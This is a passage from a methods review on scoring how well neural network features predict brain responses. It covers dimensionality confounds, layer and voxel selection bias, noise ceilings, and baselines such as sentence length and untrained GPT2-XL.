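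Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and passed it through a fixed random transformation with 128 to 2,048 output columns. More columns gave a higher intrinsic dimension and always a higher score. But beyond an intrinsic dimension of about 150, the score levelled off near a correlation of 0.04, while trained layers with lower intrinsic dimensions scored above 0.1. High intrinsic dimension alone therefore cannot explain the trained layers' scores.

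The random features covered a range of dimensions but did not match the trained layers one to one. They also differed from trained layers in more than learned structure, because a random vector for a word carries no information about preceding words or which other words have similar meanings. The experiment rules out dimension alone as an explanation but doesn't identify which of the missing properties matters most.

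Cheng and colleagues describe high intrinsic dimension as necessary for good prediction, but one of their experiments counts against this. When they retrained a speech model on brain recordings, its encoding score, its intrinsic dimension and the amount of word meaning in its activations all rose. When they retrained it to imitate the activations of a larger language model, the score and the word meaning also rose, but the intrinsic dimension did not. This suggests that better features can improve a score without adding dimensions.

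The feature-richness argument gives the score a meaningful cause, since the layers with high scores also did well on tests of word order and meaning. But intrinsic dimension gives only the number of independent ways in which the activations vary, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so anyone trying to interpret the network still has to find and describe the features.

### A brain map that changed between 64 and 128 dimensions

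The number of dimensions a researcher keeps can change the conclusion about where the brain represents something. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed scans of 66 people aged 5 to 22 who watched two animated film clips lasting about 13 minutes in total. They used banded ridge regression to predict the average signal in each of 114 brain regions from three groups of features: 128 components from the first layer of an image network, 64 components from AI-generated scene descriptions, and six social features, such as the number of people on screen.

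In the main analysis, Huang and colleagues kept 64 components of the scene descriptions, and the descriptions predicted activity mostly in visual regions and regions that direct attention. With 128 components and the same descriptions, brain data and regression method, the descriptions predicted activity in most of the cortex. They also now did better than the image features in some regions involved in planning and control, while the map for the image features stayed much the same. Depending on the number of components, a reader might therefore conclude that scene descriptions engage a few specialized regions or nearly all of the cortex.

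Part of the change may come from how the regression divides credit between overlapping features. Huang and colleagues raise this possibility because the descriptions and the image features partly predict each other. The split into training and test data is another possible cause. They alternated short blocks of film between the two sets, and for these maps each block lasted 16 scans, or about 13 seconds. That is hardly longer than the blood response to a single event, and they report no gap between blocks. They also smoothed the description features over time, so neighbouring blocks had similar features. More components could then help the regression interpolate between neighbouring scans.

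Their own checks are consistent with such a leak. In the attention network, the contribution of the 64-component descriptions, averaged over the three age groups, fell from about 0.017 with blocks of 10 scans to about 0.008 with blocks of 20. Longer blocks leave fewer test scans close to a training scan, but they can also make prediction harder for other reasons. Repeating the comparison of 64 and 128 components on a whole held-out film would show how much of the wider map remains.

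### Fair comparisons between large and small feature spaces

The simplest control is to reduce every feature space to the same number of columns before fitting the regression. Principal components keep the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that predict the voxel. A random projection replaces the columns with fewer random mixtures of them, which retains a little of every direction. The result varies between draws, so researchers should average over many. Whichever method they use, they should fit it on the training data or on separate stimuli, as Elmoznino and Bonner did. Huang and colleagues fitted their components to both complete clips, including the parts they used for testing.

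Two layers with the same number of columns can still differ in effective dimensionality, as the two four-column layers showed. Researchers can also control for this difference by rescaling the principal components of both layers to the same set of variances. Any remaining difference in scores must then come from the directions themselves. Rescaling helps diagnose why the scores differ, but it doesn't make them fairer, because it amplifies directions that the network may barely use.

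A random feature space with the same number of columns and the same dimension as the layer gives a baseline for size alone. It must be a fixed function of the stimulus, such as a random transformation of pixels or word vectors. Numbers drawn afresh for every scan would predict nothing on held-out data, so any layer would score higher. For stories and films, the random features should also change as slowly as the layer's features. Otherwise the layer could score higher because of autocorrelation, which inflated GPT2-XL's scores under shuffled splits.

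Since no single size is right for every comparison, researchers should plot the score against the number of components, for example 8, 16, 32 and so on up to the full layer. Suppose one layer reaches a correlation of 0.10 with 10 components and then levels off, while another starts at 0.02 and reaches 0.12 with 500. The second scores higher at full size, but the first reaches nearly the same score with far fewer directions, so a person has much less to describe. It is also useful to plot the score against the amount of training data, because Canatar and colleagues expect rankings to change as the regression learns the weaker directions.

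The horizontal axis can also show the number of units the regression uses. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) used sparse regression to limit how many units of an image network could contribute to each prediction. Trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from networks with random weights when the regression could use only very few units. With unlimited units, a regression can combine many poor predictors into a good one, which hides differences in how the networks arrange their information.

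## Choosing regions, voxels and layers without inflating the score

A network with 48 layers and a scan with 100,000 voxels produce 4.8 million encoding scores for one person. Researchers report only a few numbers from these, usually the average over one brain region for the layer that scored best there. Regional overfitting occurs when the choice of region or layer raises the reported score, but the increase doesn't carry over to other data, people or regions. Separating the training and test data cleanly and fitting the regression well don't prevent this, because researchers make these choices after the fitting.

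### The best of 48 layers

Suppose a voxel's recordings are pure noise and the test set has 100 independent scans. The correlation between the recordings and any fixed prediction then averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{99} \approx 0.1$. A single layer would score above 0.2 only about 2 per cent of the time. But if a researcher tries 48 layers whose predictions are independent and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 0.22, or 2.2 standard deviations above zero.

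Real layers give similar predictions because each one starts from the output of earlier layers, so there are fewer separate chances of a lucky score. If the predictions of every pair of layers have a correlation of $c$, the expected best score is about $0.22\sqrt{1-c}$, which is 0.07 when $c$ is 0.9. Autocorrelation raises the expected best score. If 100 scans carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, it doubles, because the standard deviation doubles.

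If researchers pick the best layer separately for each voxel, the regional average is still inflated by the full 0.22. If they pick one layer for the whole region, much of the noise averages out. With 100 voxels whose noise is independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the best of 48 independent layers would reach about 0.02 by chance. If the voxels share some noise, the figure falls between 0.02 and 0.22. This may be why Hadidi and colleagues, who picked one layer for all the voxels, got nearly identical results when they chose it on validation data instead.

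The best-scoring layer can be less stable than the score. Feghhi and colleagues scored ten copies of GPT2-XL with different random weights on the larger Pereira experiment. The best layer was the input layer in six copies, the first intermediate layer in three and layer 19 in one. A researcher who tested only that last copy might have tried to explain why layer 19 resembles the brain.

Taking a maximum can also bias a comparison less visibly. Feghhi and colleagues used each voxel's best-scoring combination of feature spaces, which slightly favours whichever side has more combinations to choose from. This bias worked against their own argument, because it made GPT2-XL appear to add more to the timing features than it did.

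### Voxels chosen by their own scores

Selecting voxels by the score that a paper later reports is circular. If 1,000 voxels contained only noise, the best-scoring tenth would have an average correlation of about 0.18 on the same 100 test scans, but zero on fresh scans. Selection also inflates the scores of voxels with a real response, though less, because a voxel is more likely to be selected if noise happened to raise its score. Reporting the average over "significantly predicted" voxels is also circular if the significance test used the same scans.

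Researchers can avoid inflating the score by choosing voxels without using the network's test scores. They can use an anatomical atlas, a separate scan that locates the region (for example, by comparing responses to faces and objects), or a measure of how consistently each voxel responds to repeats of the same stimulus.

Researchers can also repeat the analysis without the selection. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) compared 29 image networks with scans of three people. In one analysis they left out the network units they couldn't predict from brain activity, on average 42.9 per cent of the units. When they put these units back, the networks' results correlated at 0.91 with the original ones, so the selection had little effect on how the networks compared.

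### Tuning a network to one region

Researchers often revise a network and keep the version that best predicts a particular brain region. Each revision gives them another chance of getting a high score by luck. Even a real improvement may be specific to that region. Nonaka and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet, an early image network, with zero to five fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Versions with more of these layers tended to predict higher visual areas better. Tuning the network on V1 could therefore lead a researcher to choose a different version than tuning it on a higher area.

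Comparisons between existing networks also depend on the region. Yang and colleagues found that MAE and SAM did relatively well in early visual areas, while CLIP and DINOv2 did relatively well in high-level ones. A benchmark built on one region can therefore favour one network over another even without any tuning.

The most direct form of tuning is to train the network on the region's own responses. Khosla and Wehbe did this in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) for several high-level visual regions, including areas that respond to faces, bodies and words. Their networks predicted responses to new images about as well as the best networks trained on other tasks. Because the images were new, the scores reflect something real about these regions. But a network trained to predict a region can be expected to score well there, and they used prediction only to check their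 networks before studying them in other ways.

Testing on several datasets helps distinguish general improvements from quirks of one benchmark. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* calls the lack of such tests under a consistent procedure a major obstacle for this reason.

### Averaging over a region

The boundary of a region can change its score. Suppose two regions each contain 50 voxels with a correlation of 0.3, and their other voxels score zero. If one region has 100 voxels and the other has 500, their averages are 0.15 and 0.03, even though the network predicts the same number of voxels equally well in both.

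Many researchers also clip negative scores to zero before averaging. Feghhi and colleagues did so to stop noisy voxels from strongly affecting the result. The concern is reasonable, because one voxel at −1 cancels ten voxels at 0.1. But clipping also hides failures. If half of a region's voxels have an $R^2$ of 0.1 and the other half −0.3, clipping raises the average from −0.1 to 0.05.

Clipping also raises chance performance above zero. With 100 independent test scans, noise voxels have an average correlation of about 0.04 after clipping, and with 25 scans it is about 0.08. A small positive average may therefore be only noise. Researchers should report the average with and without clipping, and calculate the chance level by clipping scores from shuffled data in the same way.

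Averaging the voxels' signals before fitting the regression can give a much higher score than the individual voxels do, even with the same network features, because averaging reduces independent noise. Suppose 12 voxels share a signal with a variance of 1, and each also has independent noise with a variance of 3. The highest correlation that any model could reach is 0.50 for a single voxel but 0.89 for their average. The small listening dataset that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed had one averaged signal for each functional region, which left 60 signals for five people.

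### Estimating the noise ceiling

Regions also differ in how noisy their recordings are, so researchers often divide each score by a noise ceiling. As *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives, the ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the share of the response's variance that the stimulus reliably produces. If this signal has variance $\sigma_s^2$, each showing of a stimulus adds noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and researchers average $n$ showings, the ceiling is

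$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}} .$$

Researchers can't observe the signal directly, so they have to estimate the ceiling from repeated showings. In the split-half method, they divide the repeats into two random halves, average each half and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two averages. Each half contains only half the repeats, so its average is noisier than the average of all of them. The Spearman–Brown correction adjusts for this and gives the reliability of the full average, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root:

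$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}} .$$

The table shows how two different ceilings change a raw correlation of 0.30.

| Split-half correlation | Reliability | Ceiling | 0.30 divided by the ceiling | 0.30 divided by the reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.143 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.087 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

The normalised score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 even though the network predicts no better. The two split-half correlations differ by less than 0.06, but with 100 test stimuli, a single split-half correlation this low has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the two regions might not differ in noise.

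The last column shows a mistake that van Bree and co-workers corrected in 2025 in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain*. Reliability is calculated as a correlation, but it gives the maximum share of variance that a perfect model could explain. Researchers who compare it directly with a model's correlation therefore set the ceiling too low and make the model look too good. Their literature analysis suggests that this is the most common reading of split-half ceilings. The mistake is obvious in the table because the results exceed 1, but it is harder to notice in less noisy data. With a reliability of 0.64, a correlation of 0.48 should be divided by the square root of the reliability, 0.80, which gives 0.60. Dividing by the reliability itself gives 0.75. If the score is $R^2$, the reliability is the right ceiling.

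Dividing each voxel's score by its ceiling also gives noisy voxels too much influence. Suppose one voxel scores 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60, and another scores 0.06 with an estimated ceiling of 0.05. Their normalised scores are 0.5 and 1.2, which average 0.85, although only the first voxel has a clear response. Dividing the average score by the average ceiling gives 0.55. *Measured or Real* (2026) found the same weakness in measurements of artificial networks. In 70 of 100 image classes, correcting a correlation for noise gave a value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Researchers can exclude voxels whose reliability they can't distinguish from zero, provided they set the rule before looking at the network's scores.

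### Why common estimates can be too low

Repeated showings are often unavailable for films and stories, because each person sees or hears them once. Researchers then estimate the ceiling by comparing people. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed three ways of doing this:

- Leave-one-out correlation compares one person's response with the average response of the others.
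- Trial-to-mean correlation makes the same comparison, but includes the person in the average.
- Leave-one-out prediction fits a regression that predicts one person's voxel from the other people's voxels, then extrapolates the result to an unlimited number of people.

They also analysed the split-half method and one that estimates noise from how much responses to the same stimulus vary. They derived formulas for all the methods except leave-one-out prediction, and compared the methods on simulated data and real fMRI and electroencephalography recordings.

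If the signal is the same on every repeat, the split-half and variance methods work well with enough stimuli. *Methods for computing the maximum performance* (2019) found that the two gave similar results and approached the true ceiling in simulations. For single responses, leave-one-out correlation is too low and trial-to-mean correlation is usually too high, so the true value usually lies between them.

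All five methods can underestimate the ceiling when the responses come from different people. The same voxel location may respond to a different mixture of signals in each person. Comparing people treats part of this difference as noise, but an encoding model can predict the difference because researchers fit the model to each person separately. In the simulations, trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more people, so researchers can't use it as an upper limit. When the recording is limited, the regression in leave-one-out prediction also becomes less accurate with each additional person, because each one adds more voxels.

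Maier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often score above ceilings from leave-one-out prediction. It also weakens the 2021 claim by Schrimpf and co-workers that GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Their study introduced the method, and a network that matches an underestimated ceiling may still miss much of the response. Schrimpf also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

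Ceiling estimates can also be too high for voxels with weak signals. Noise sometimes makes the quantity under the square root negative, and researchers replace it with zero. This removes the low errors but keeps the high ones, so the average estimate rises. Ceilings can therefore be more accurate in some regions than in others. In recordings of 16 people watching a 48-minute television episode, the split-half and variance estimates stabilized quickly in V1 as the recording got longer, but more slowly in inferior temporal cortex, where the signal was weaker.

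When only a lower limit on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised one. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a ceiling of at least 0.40 gives an interval of 0.30 to 0.75. That interval is wide, but the recordings alone can't narrow it much.

Even an accurate ceiling includes more than neural computation. If a scene changes everyone's heart rate or draws their gaze to the same place, the resulting signal is repeatable and counts towards the ceiling. The ceiling also includes responses peculiar to one person. Maier and colleagues note that a test of whether a network is brain-like should count only the signals that most people share, which would lower the true ceiling.

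### Do the same layers match the same regions elsewhere?

Researchers use the best-matching layers to argue that a network and the visual system process images in the same order. Nonaka and colleagues measured how closely the two orders match. For each voxel, they found the layer that best predicted it, then calculated the rank correlation between the layer's position and the region's position, from V1 to higher visual cortex. They also found the region that best predicted each network unit, calculated the same correlation, and averaged the two results into a brain hierarchy score. AlexNet scored 0.42 and ResNet-152-v2, a much deeper network, scored 0.14. Predicting one person's voxels from another's gave 0.59, which they treated as the upper limit.

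Networks that were better at recognising objects were less brain-like in the order of their layers (correlation −0.73). But they were better at predicting individual regions, with correlations of 0.76 for V4 and 0.68 for higher visual cortex. A researcher could therefore use the same scans to argue that better image networks are more brain-like, based on the regional scores, or less brain-like, based on the order of the layers.

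The result also depended on the method. Across the 29 networks, the encoding and decoding versions of the hierarchy score correlated at only 0.54, and the encoding version was less consistent between people. Dividing higher visual cortex into three parts made almost no difference. But when Nonaka and colleagues used patterns of resting activity to draw all the region boundaries, the average hierarchy score fell to 0.04 with five regions and 0.02 with ten. So the correspondence held for the conventional visual areas but not for every reasonable way of dividing the cortex.

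Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used a stricter test. They replaced a layer's activity with brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise the object. In three datasets, every region along the ventral visual pathway matched later layers best, so early regions no longer matched early layers. They conclude that even early regions contain information about object categories, possibly because later regions send it back. But late layers may have done better partly because errors in the substituted activity pass through fewer layers before the network's decision.

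*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison on the Natural Scenes Dataset, analysed 594 vision models and 36 language models. The dataset contains scans of people viewing thousands of photographs. The study used centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities between images in a layer with the pattern in a brain region, without fitting regression weights. Vision models matched the brain best in their last layers, and language models matched it best near the middle. This pattern was consistent across people, with correlations between participants of at least 0.970 for vision models and 0.997 for language models.

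Shen and colleagues attribute this consistency to universal computational principles, but all the participants came from one dataset, with one kind of stimulus and one method of analysis. The agreement makes it unlikely that one unusual person produced the pattern, but it can't show whether the pattern would hold with different images or another method.

The match between layers and brain regions also varies between networks and depends on which property is compared. Yang and colleagues found that many networks lost their brain-like layer order as they got larger, while CLIP's improved. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that the brain's representation of an object becomes more stable under changes in viewing conditions from lower to higher visual areas. In 14 image networks, object representations became less stable from lower to higher layers. So a network's layers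 can follow the brain's order in which regions they predict, yet show the opposite trend in how stable their object representations are.

The choice of input image size is also easy to overlook. A unit in an image network responds to a patch of a fixed number of pixels, so enlarging the image makes that patch cover less of the scene. A layer may therefore match a region mainly because its units and the region's neurons respond to patches of similar size. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reduces this problem by using validation data to choose the image resolution.

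Different networks tend to score alike, which also makes it hard to establish a correspondence between a network and the brain in one region. Conwell and colleagues found this tendency among 224 models in their 2024 study *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, which used more than 1.8 billion regressions. They suggest that the standard methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible.

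### Choosing and reporting regional scores

To avoid inflating the score, researchers can choose the layer, voxels and image size with the same nested cross-validation they use to choose the penalty. Holding out people is a stricter check. With eight participants, researchers can choose the layer using seven, score it in the eighth, and repeat until each person has been held out once. They still have to fit new regression weights for each held-out person, so this tests only whether the choice of layer carries over to new people.

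A paper should also show the scores that the researchers didn't select. A map of every voxel and a curve across all the layers let readers see whether one region or layer stands out. If layers 20 to 30 score almost the same, the data support that range rather than a single best layer. Researchers can measure this uncertainty by resampling the test stimuli and counting how often the best layer changes. The paper should also state how many feature dimensions they kept, since that number can change the map.

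Testing many voxels requires a correction too. With 10,000 noise voxels and a threshold of 0.05, about 500 will appear significant. False discovery rate correction limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as significant. Feghhi and colleagues applied this correction when testing whether an untrained GPT2-XL improved predictions beyond sentence length and position. In the larger Pereira experiment, 1.83 per cent of voxels passed the uncorrected threshold, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, and none passed after correction.

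If researchers have already picked the best layer on the test data, a permutation test can account for that choice:

1. Shuffle the test recordings relative to the predictions, moving whole passages or blocks to preserve the autocorrelation.
2. Score every layer on the shuffled data and record the highest regional score.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the highest shuffled score is at least as large as the real one.

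Choosing the best layer inflates the shuffled scores just as it inflates the real one, and the shuffled scores automatically account for the similarity between layers. The test therefore shows whether the best score is higher than chance would produce. That score is still biased upwards, so researchers need fresh data to estimate its true size.

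## Comparing the network with simple, random and untrained baselines

A layer can predict new brain responses better than chance even when the score reflects nothing the network has learned. For instance, longer sentences may produce stronger responses, and many networks' features reflect sentence length. To test for such explanations, researchers fit the same voxels with a simpler feature space and measure how much adding the network's features improves the predictions.

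### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What it contains | What the network shows by improving on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus properties | Sentence length, position in the passage or words per second; for images, brightness and contrast | These properties alone do not explain the score |
| Static word embeddings | One fixed vector per word, whatever the context | Context, or richer information about words, contributes |
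| Time-shifted features | The network's own features, moved to the wrong time | The score depends on what the person saw or heard at that moment |
| Untrained copy | The same network design with random weights | Training contributes |

The timing-only features and the random features of matched size from earlier sections do the same job for autocorrelation and dimensionality.

Time shifts are usually circular, meaning that researchers move the features by several minutes, for example, and wrap the end round to the start. This keeps the number of columns, their variances and nearly all of their autocorrelation. A shift of a few seconds is a poor control because slowly changing features would still resemble the unshifted ones.

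One baseline can't replace another. For example, a network might beat its untrained copy only because it has learned what individual words mean, which static word embeddings also capture.

### Calculating what the network adds

Researchers use variance partitioning to measure how much of the fMRI variance a network explains that a baseline does not. Comparing their scores isn't enough, because a network can outscore a baseline and add little to it, or score lower and still explain some variance that the baseline misses. The example below uses four test sentences and invented numbers, with sentence length and position as the baseline.

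| Recorded signal | Baseline prediction | Network prediction | Joint prediction | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

The squared recordings sum to 20. The squared errors sum to 8 for the baseline, 10 for the network and 6 for the two combined, so the $R^2$ values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The variance unique to the network is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. That is 20 per cent of the network's score, so the baseline accounts for the other 80 per cent.

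A paired test assesses whether the gain could be due to chance. Adding the network reduces the squared error by 3 for the first sentence, increases it by 1 for the second and does not change it for the others. The average reduction is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.87. If the network added nothing, a one-sided t-test would give a result at least this favourable about 30 per cent of the time.

### Sentence length and position in an untrained GPT2-XL

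In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models predicted brain activity surprisingly well. This led to speculation that the transformer design makes a network's computations more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues tested a simpler explanation on the Pereira reading data with contiguous splits. Their baseline had five columns, one for the number of words in the sentence and four for its position in the passage.

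In both experiments, length and position together scored higher than any combination that included the untrained GPT2-XL. When the researchers chose the best combination for each voxel, length and position accounted for 98.4 per cent of what the untrained network explained in the larger experiment and 100 per cent in the smaller one. After correction for multiple tests, adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel. The test was not unusually strict, since it tends to give too many positive results when errors are correlated, as they are here.

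A network with random weights can encode sentence length because its first layer uses a function called GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. For normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the outputs average about 0.28. This gives the features of every token (a word or part of a word) a common component. Feghhi and colleagues summed the features of all tokens in a sentence, so this component grew with sentence length. At 0.28 per token, it would reach 1.4 for five tokens and 4.2 for fifteen. Random variation would obscure this trend in a single unit, but a regression can detect it by combining many units.

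GPT2-XL also encodes position by adding to each token a vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage. The opening sentences of different passages therefore get similar features, and the regression can learn the typical response to an opening sentence.

An untrained network has learned nothing that a person could interpret, but it gets a positive score. So a positive score alone is not evidence that a network's learned features are interpretable.

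### What the trained GPT2-XL added

Feghhi and colleagues then compared the trained network with increasingly complex features. They started with length and position, then added static word embeddings, and then sense embeddings, which distinguish a computer mouse from the animal. To represent sentence structure, they replaced each sentence's content words with others that had the same grammatical role. They ran 100 of these variants through GPT2-XL and averaged the activations, which mainly leaves what the variants have in common.

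The table gives the average $R^2$. Each row after the second shows the best combination that includes the newly added features.

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Adding static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Adding sense embeddings | 0.0260 | 0.0398 |
| Adding sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
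| Adding GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

In the smaller experiment, length, position and static word embeddings scored higher than GPT2-XL. Adding the network to all the other features raised $R^2$ by 0.0051 in the larger experiment (16 per cent of the network's own score) and by 0.0024 in the smaller one (6 per cent). When the researchers chose the best combination of features for each voxel, length, position and static word embeddings accounted for 81.2 and 90.1 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the larger and smaller experiments respectively. Results were similar for RoBERTa-Large, which uses the words on both sides of each word.

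The static embeddings came from a transformer, and the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to. To check that neither step explained the result, they used GloVe, an older and simpler set of word vectors built from co-occurrence statistics, on the original text. GloVe still accounted for 85.4 and 90.1 per cent. The sentence-structure features come from GPT2-XL itself, so although they help describe what the network contributes, they don't show that a simpler model could replace it.

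These results suggest that most of the network's score reflects which words a sentence contains, how long the sentence is and where it appears, with a smaller contribution from context. The score isn't just an artefact, because word embeddings carry meaning. But small datasets favour simple features, because a regression needs many scans to learn good weights for the network's 1,600 columns. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger with more recordings per person.

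A simple feature can also correlate with real language processing. In the dataset recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, word position accounted for 81.6 per cent of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. Activity in that dataset rises over each eight-word sentence, probably because the person is putting together the sentence's meaning. Controlling for position may therefore remove part of the signal that researchers want to explain.

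### Training on stories and on code

Earlier work had shown that training raises the score. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) compared trained and untrained models using scans of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. All the untrained models scored above chance. Training raised the average correlation by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for an LSTM (a recurrent network), 0.045 for a small GPT-2 and 0.044 for a small BERT, another transformer.

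Among the untrained models, GloVe and the LSTM had the highest correlations, at about 0.063. An untrained GloVe gives each word a fixed random vector, so the regression can learn the typical response to a common word such as "the" and predict that response whenever the word recurs in the test data. This is harder with an untrained transformer because a word's vector changes with the surrounding words. Pasquiou and colleagues therefore think untrained models mostly capture similar responses to repeated words.

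The brain regions that the untrained LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT all predicted best overlapped by only 18 per cent with the regions where all three gained most from training, so training did more than strengthen the predictions that the untrained networks could already make.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) tested whether the content of the training text matters. He trained 25 copies of a small GPT-2, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. The C, assembly and machine code texts contained the same programs. He left three more copies untrained, with random weights. The table shows the average correlation over all 12 layers, which avoids having to choose a best layer.

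| Dataset | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 243 sentences (fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute, 1,000 sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank, spoken stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko, sentences (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The code-trained models scored 0.266, below the random networks' 0.274, so their score does not show that programming languages teach a network something brain-like. Models trained on stories outscored those trained on code by 0.053 on the Pereira sentences and 0.059 on the Tuckute sentences, and both differences remained significant after correction for 12 tests. The differences on the other two datasets were not significant after correction.

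The direct comparison with random weights is less certain. Every story-trained copy beat every random copy on the Pereira and Tuckute sentences, by 0.057 and 0.051 on average, but these differences were not significant after correction. Three random copies give only a rough idea of how much untrained networks vary, and adding more would take little compute because they need no training.

Parra also replaced each content word in the stories with an invented word, using the same replacement every time that word appeared. Models trained on these stories scored 0.115 on the Pereira sentences, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the originals. So models don't seem to need to have seen the test sentences' content words to benefit from story training. But Parra did not add sentence length or position to the regressions, so the results don't show how much of the story-trained models' advantage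 those features could explain.

The amount of training also varied widely between models, from about a third of the assembly code to nearly seven passes through the Python files, so the kinds of code are hard to compare with one another. The study covers only one network design and one collection of English stories.

### Untrained networks and visual cortex

Several groups have reported that untrained image networks match early visual cortex as well as trained ones. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported an RSA similarity to V1 of 0.053 for an untrained network and 0.022 for a trained one. The same researcher, Leutenegger, later revised this claim in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026), which found that ridge regression favoured the trained network in two fMRI datasets, whatever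 the level of spatial detail. In the original dataset, the trained network's correlation was higher by 0.021 to 0.045.

The untrained network's advantage in RSA came from a pattern of V1 activity shared by all the images. If researchers leave this pattern in the data, two images that both strongly activate V1 count as similar regardless of what they show, and how strongly an image activates V1 depends on contrast. Response strength affected the untrained network's similarities more than the trained network's, which made the untrained network look closer to the brain. With the shared pattern left in, the untrained network led by 0.116 in the Natural Scenes Dataset. After Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both the network and the brain data, the difference was −0.009.

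Researchers also need to specify what "untrained" means. Leutenegger tested two untrained versions of the network that differed only in the stored averages and variances used to rescale its activations. For one person, the two versions' scores differed by 0.047 with RSA but by only 0.002 with ridge regression.

The trained network scored higher than its untrained copy but lower than a much simpler baseline. Two numbers per image, average brightness and average local contrast, gave a correlation of 0.081 with V1 responses, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's 32 columns. Dividing the images into a grid raised both scores, but brightness and contrast still scored higher. Adding the network to this baseline lowered the score. However, the regression used a single penalty for both groups of features, so the network could still contain useful information that the baseline lacks.

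The study is a single-author preprint about a small network trained on images 32 pixels wide, so larger networks may do better. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used electrodes inside the brain and compared trained networks with randomly initialized ones at 278 electrodes. The trained networks had higher correlations at every electrode, by 0.107 on average.

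### L-PACT combines the controls into four tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a framework called L-PACT, which sets four tests, or gates, for claims that a language model is aligned with the brain:

1. **Prediction:** The network's features predict new recordings better than simple features and the best of several controls, such as time-shifted and random features.
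2. **Relations:** The network's pattern of similarity to different recording sites resembles the pattern among the sites themselves, more closely than the controls' patterns do.
3. **Removal:** Removing a property from the features, such as how surprising each word is, reduces prediction most for the brain responses linked to that property.
4. **Reliability:** The network's score, after comparison with the controls, reaches a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings.

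A claim must pass all four gates and hold across recordings. Jia applied the gates to 146 combinations of dataset, network, language property, brain region and time window. None passed any gate, and L-PACT classified all 146 as explained by controls.

Jia also checked whether the gates could detect a real signal. A signal planted in simulated data passed all four gates. In one dataset, brain recordings used in place of a network passed the relations gate in 744 of 864 comparisons with another run. In a second dataset, recordings from different people did not pass that gate overall.

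These checks don't show that L-PACT would detect a signal as weak as those in most real recordings. The planted signal gave a prediction score of 0.987, and the brain recordings did not have to pass the prediction or removal gates. The network features also predicted poorly. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results had a positive correlation, so in most cases the controls had little successful prediction to explain.

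The prediction gate is also hard to pass because it compares the network with the best of up to eight controls. If the network and eight controls were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the network would come first one time in nine. Requiring the network to pass several gates reduces sensitivity further. If a truly aligned network had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four gates independently, it would pass all four only 41 per cent of the time. Jia acknowledges that the framework is deliberately conservative and recommends reading its verdicts alongside the more detailed results.

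L-PACT's negative result is also weak evidence about fMRI scores in particular, because its primary data come from electrodes inside the skull and from magnetoencephalography, which accounts for 134 of the 146 combinations. The work is a single-author preprint, and the largest network tested had 1.7 billion parameters.

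## Checking whether the score follows what the network computes

Baselines show how much of a score simpler features can explain, but not whether the rest depends on what the network computes. Researchers can test this by changing the network and seeing whether its score changes, or by replacing the brain with a network whose structure they already know.

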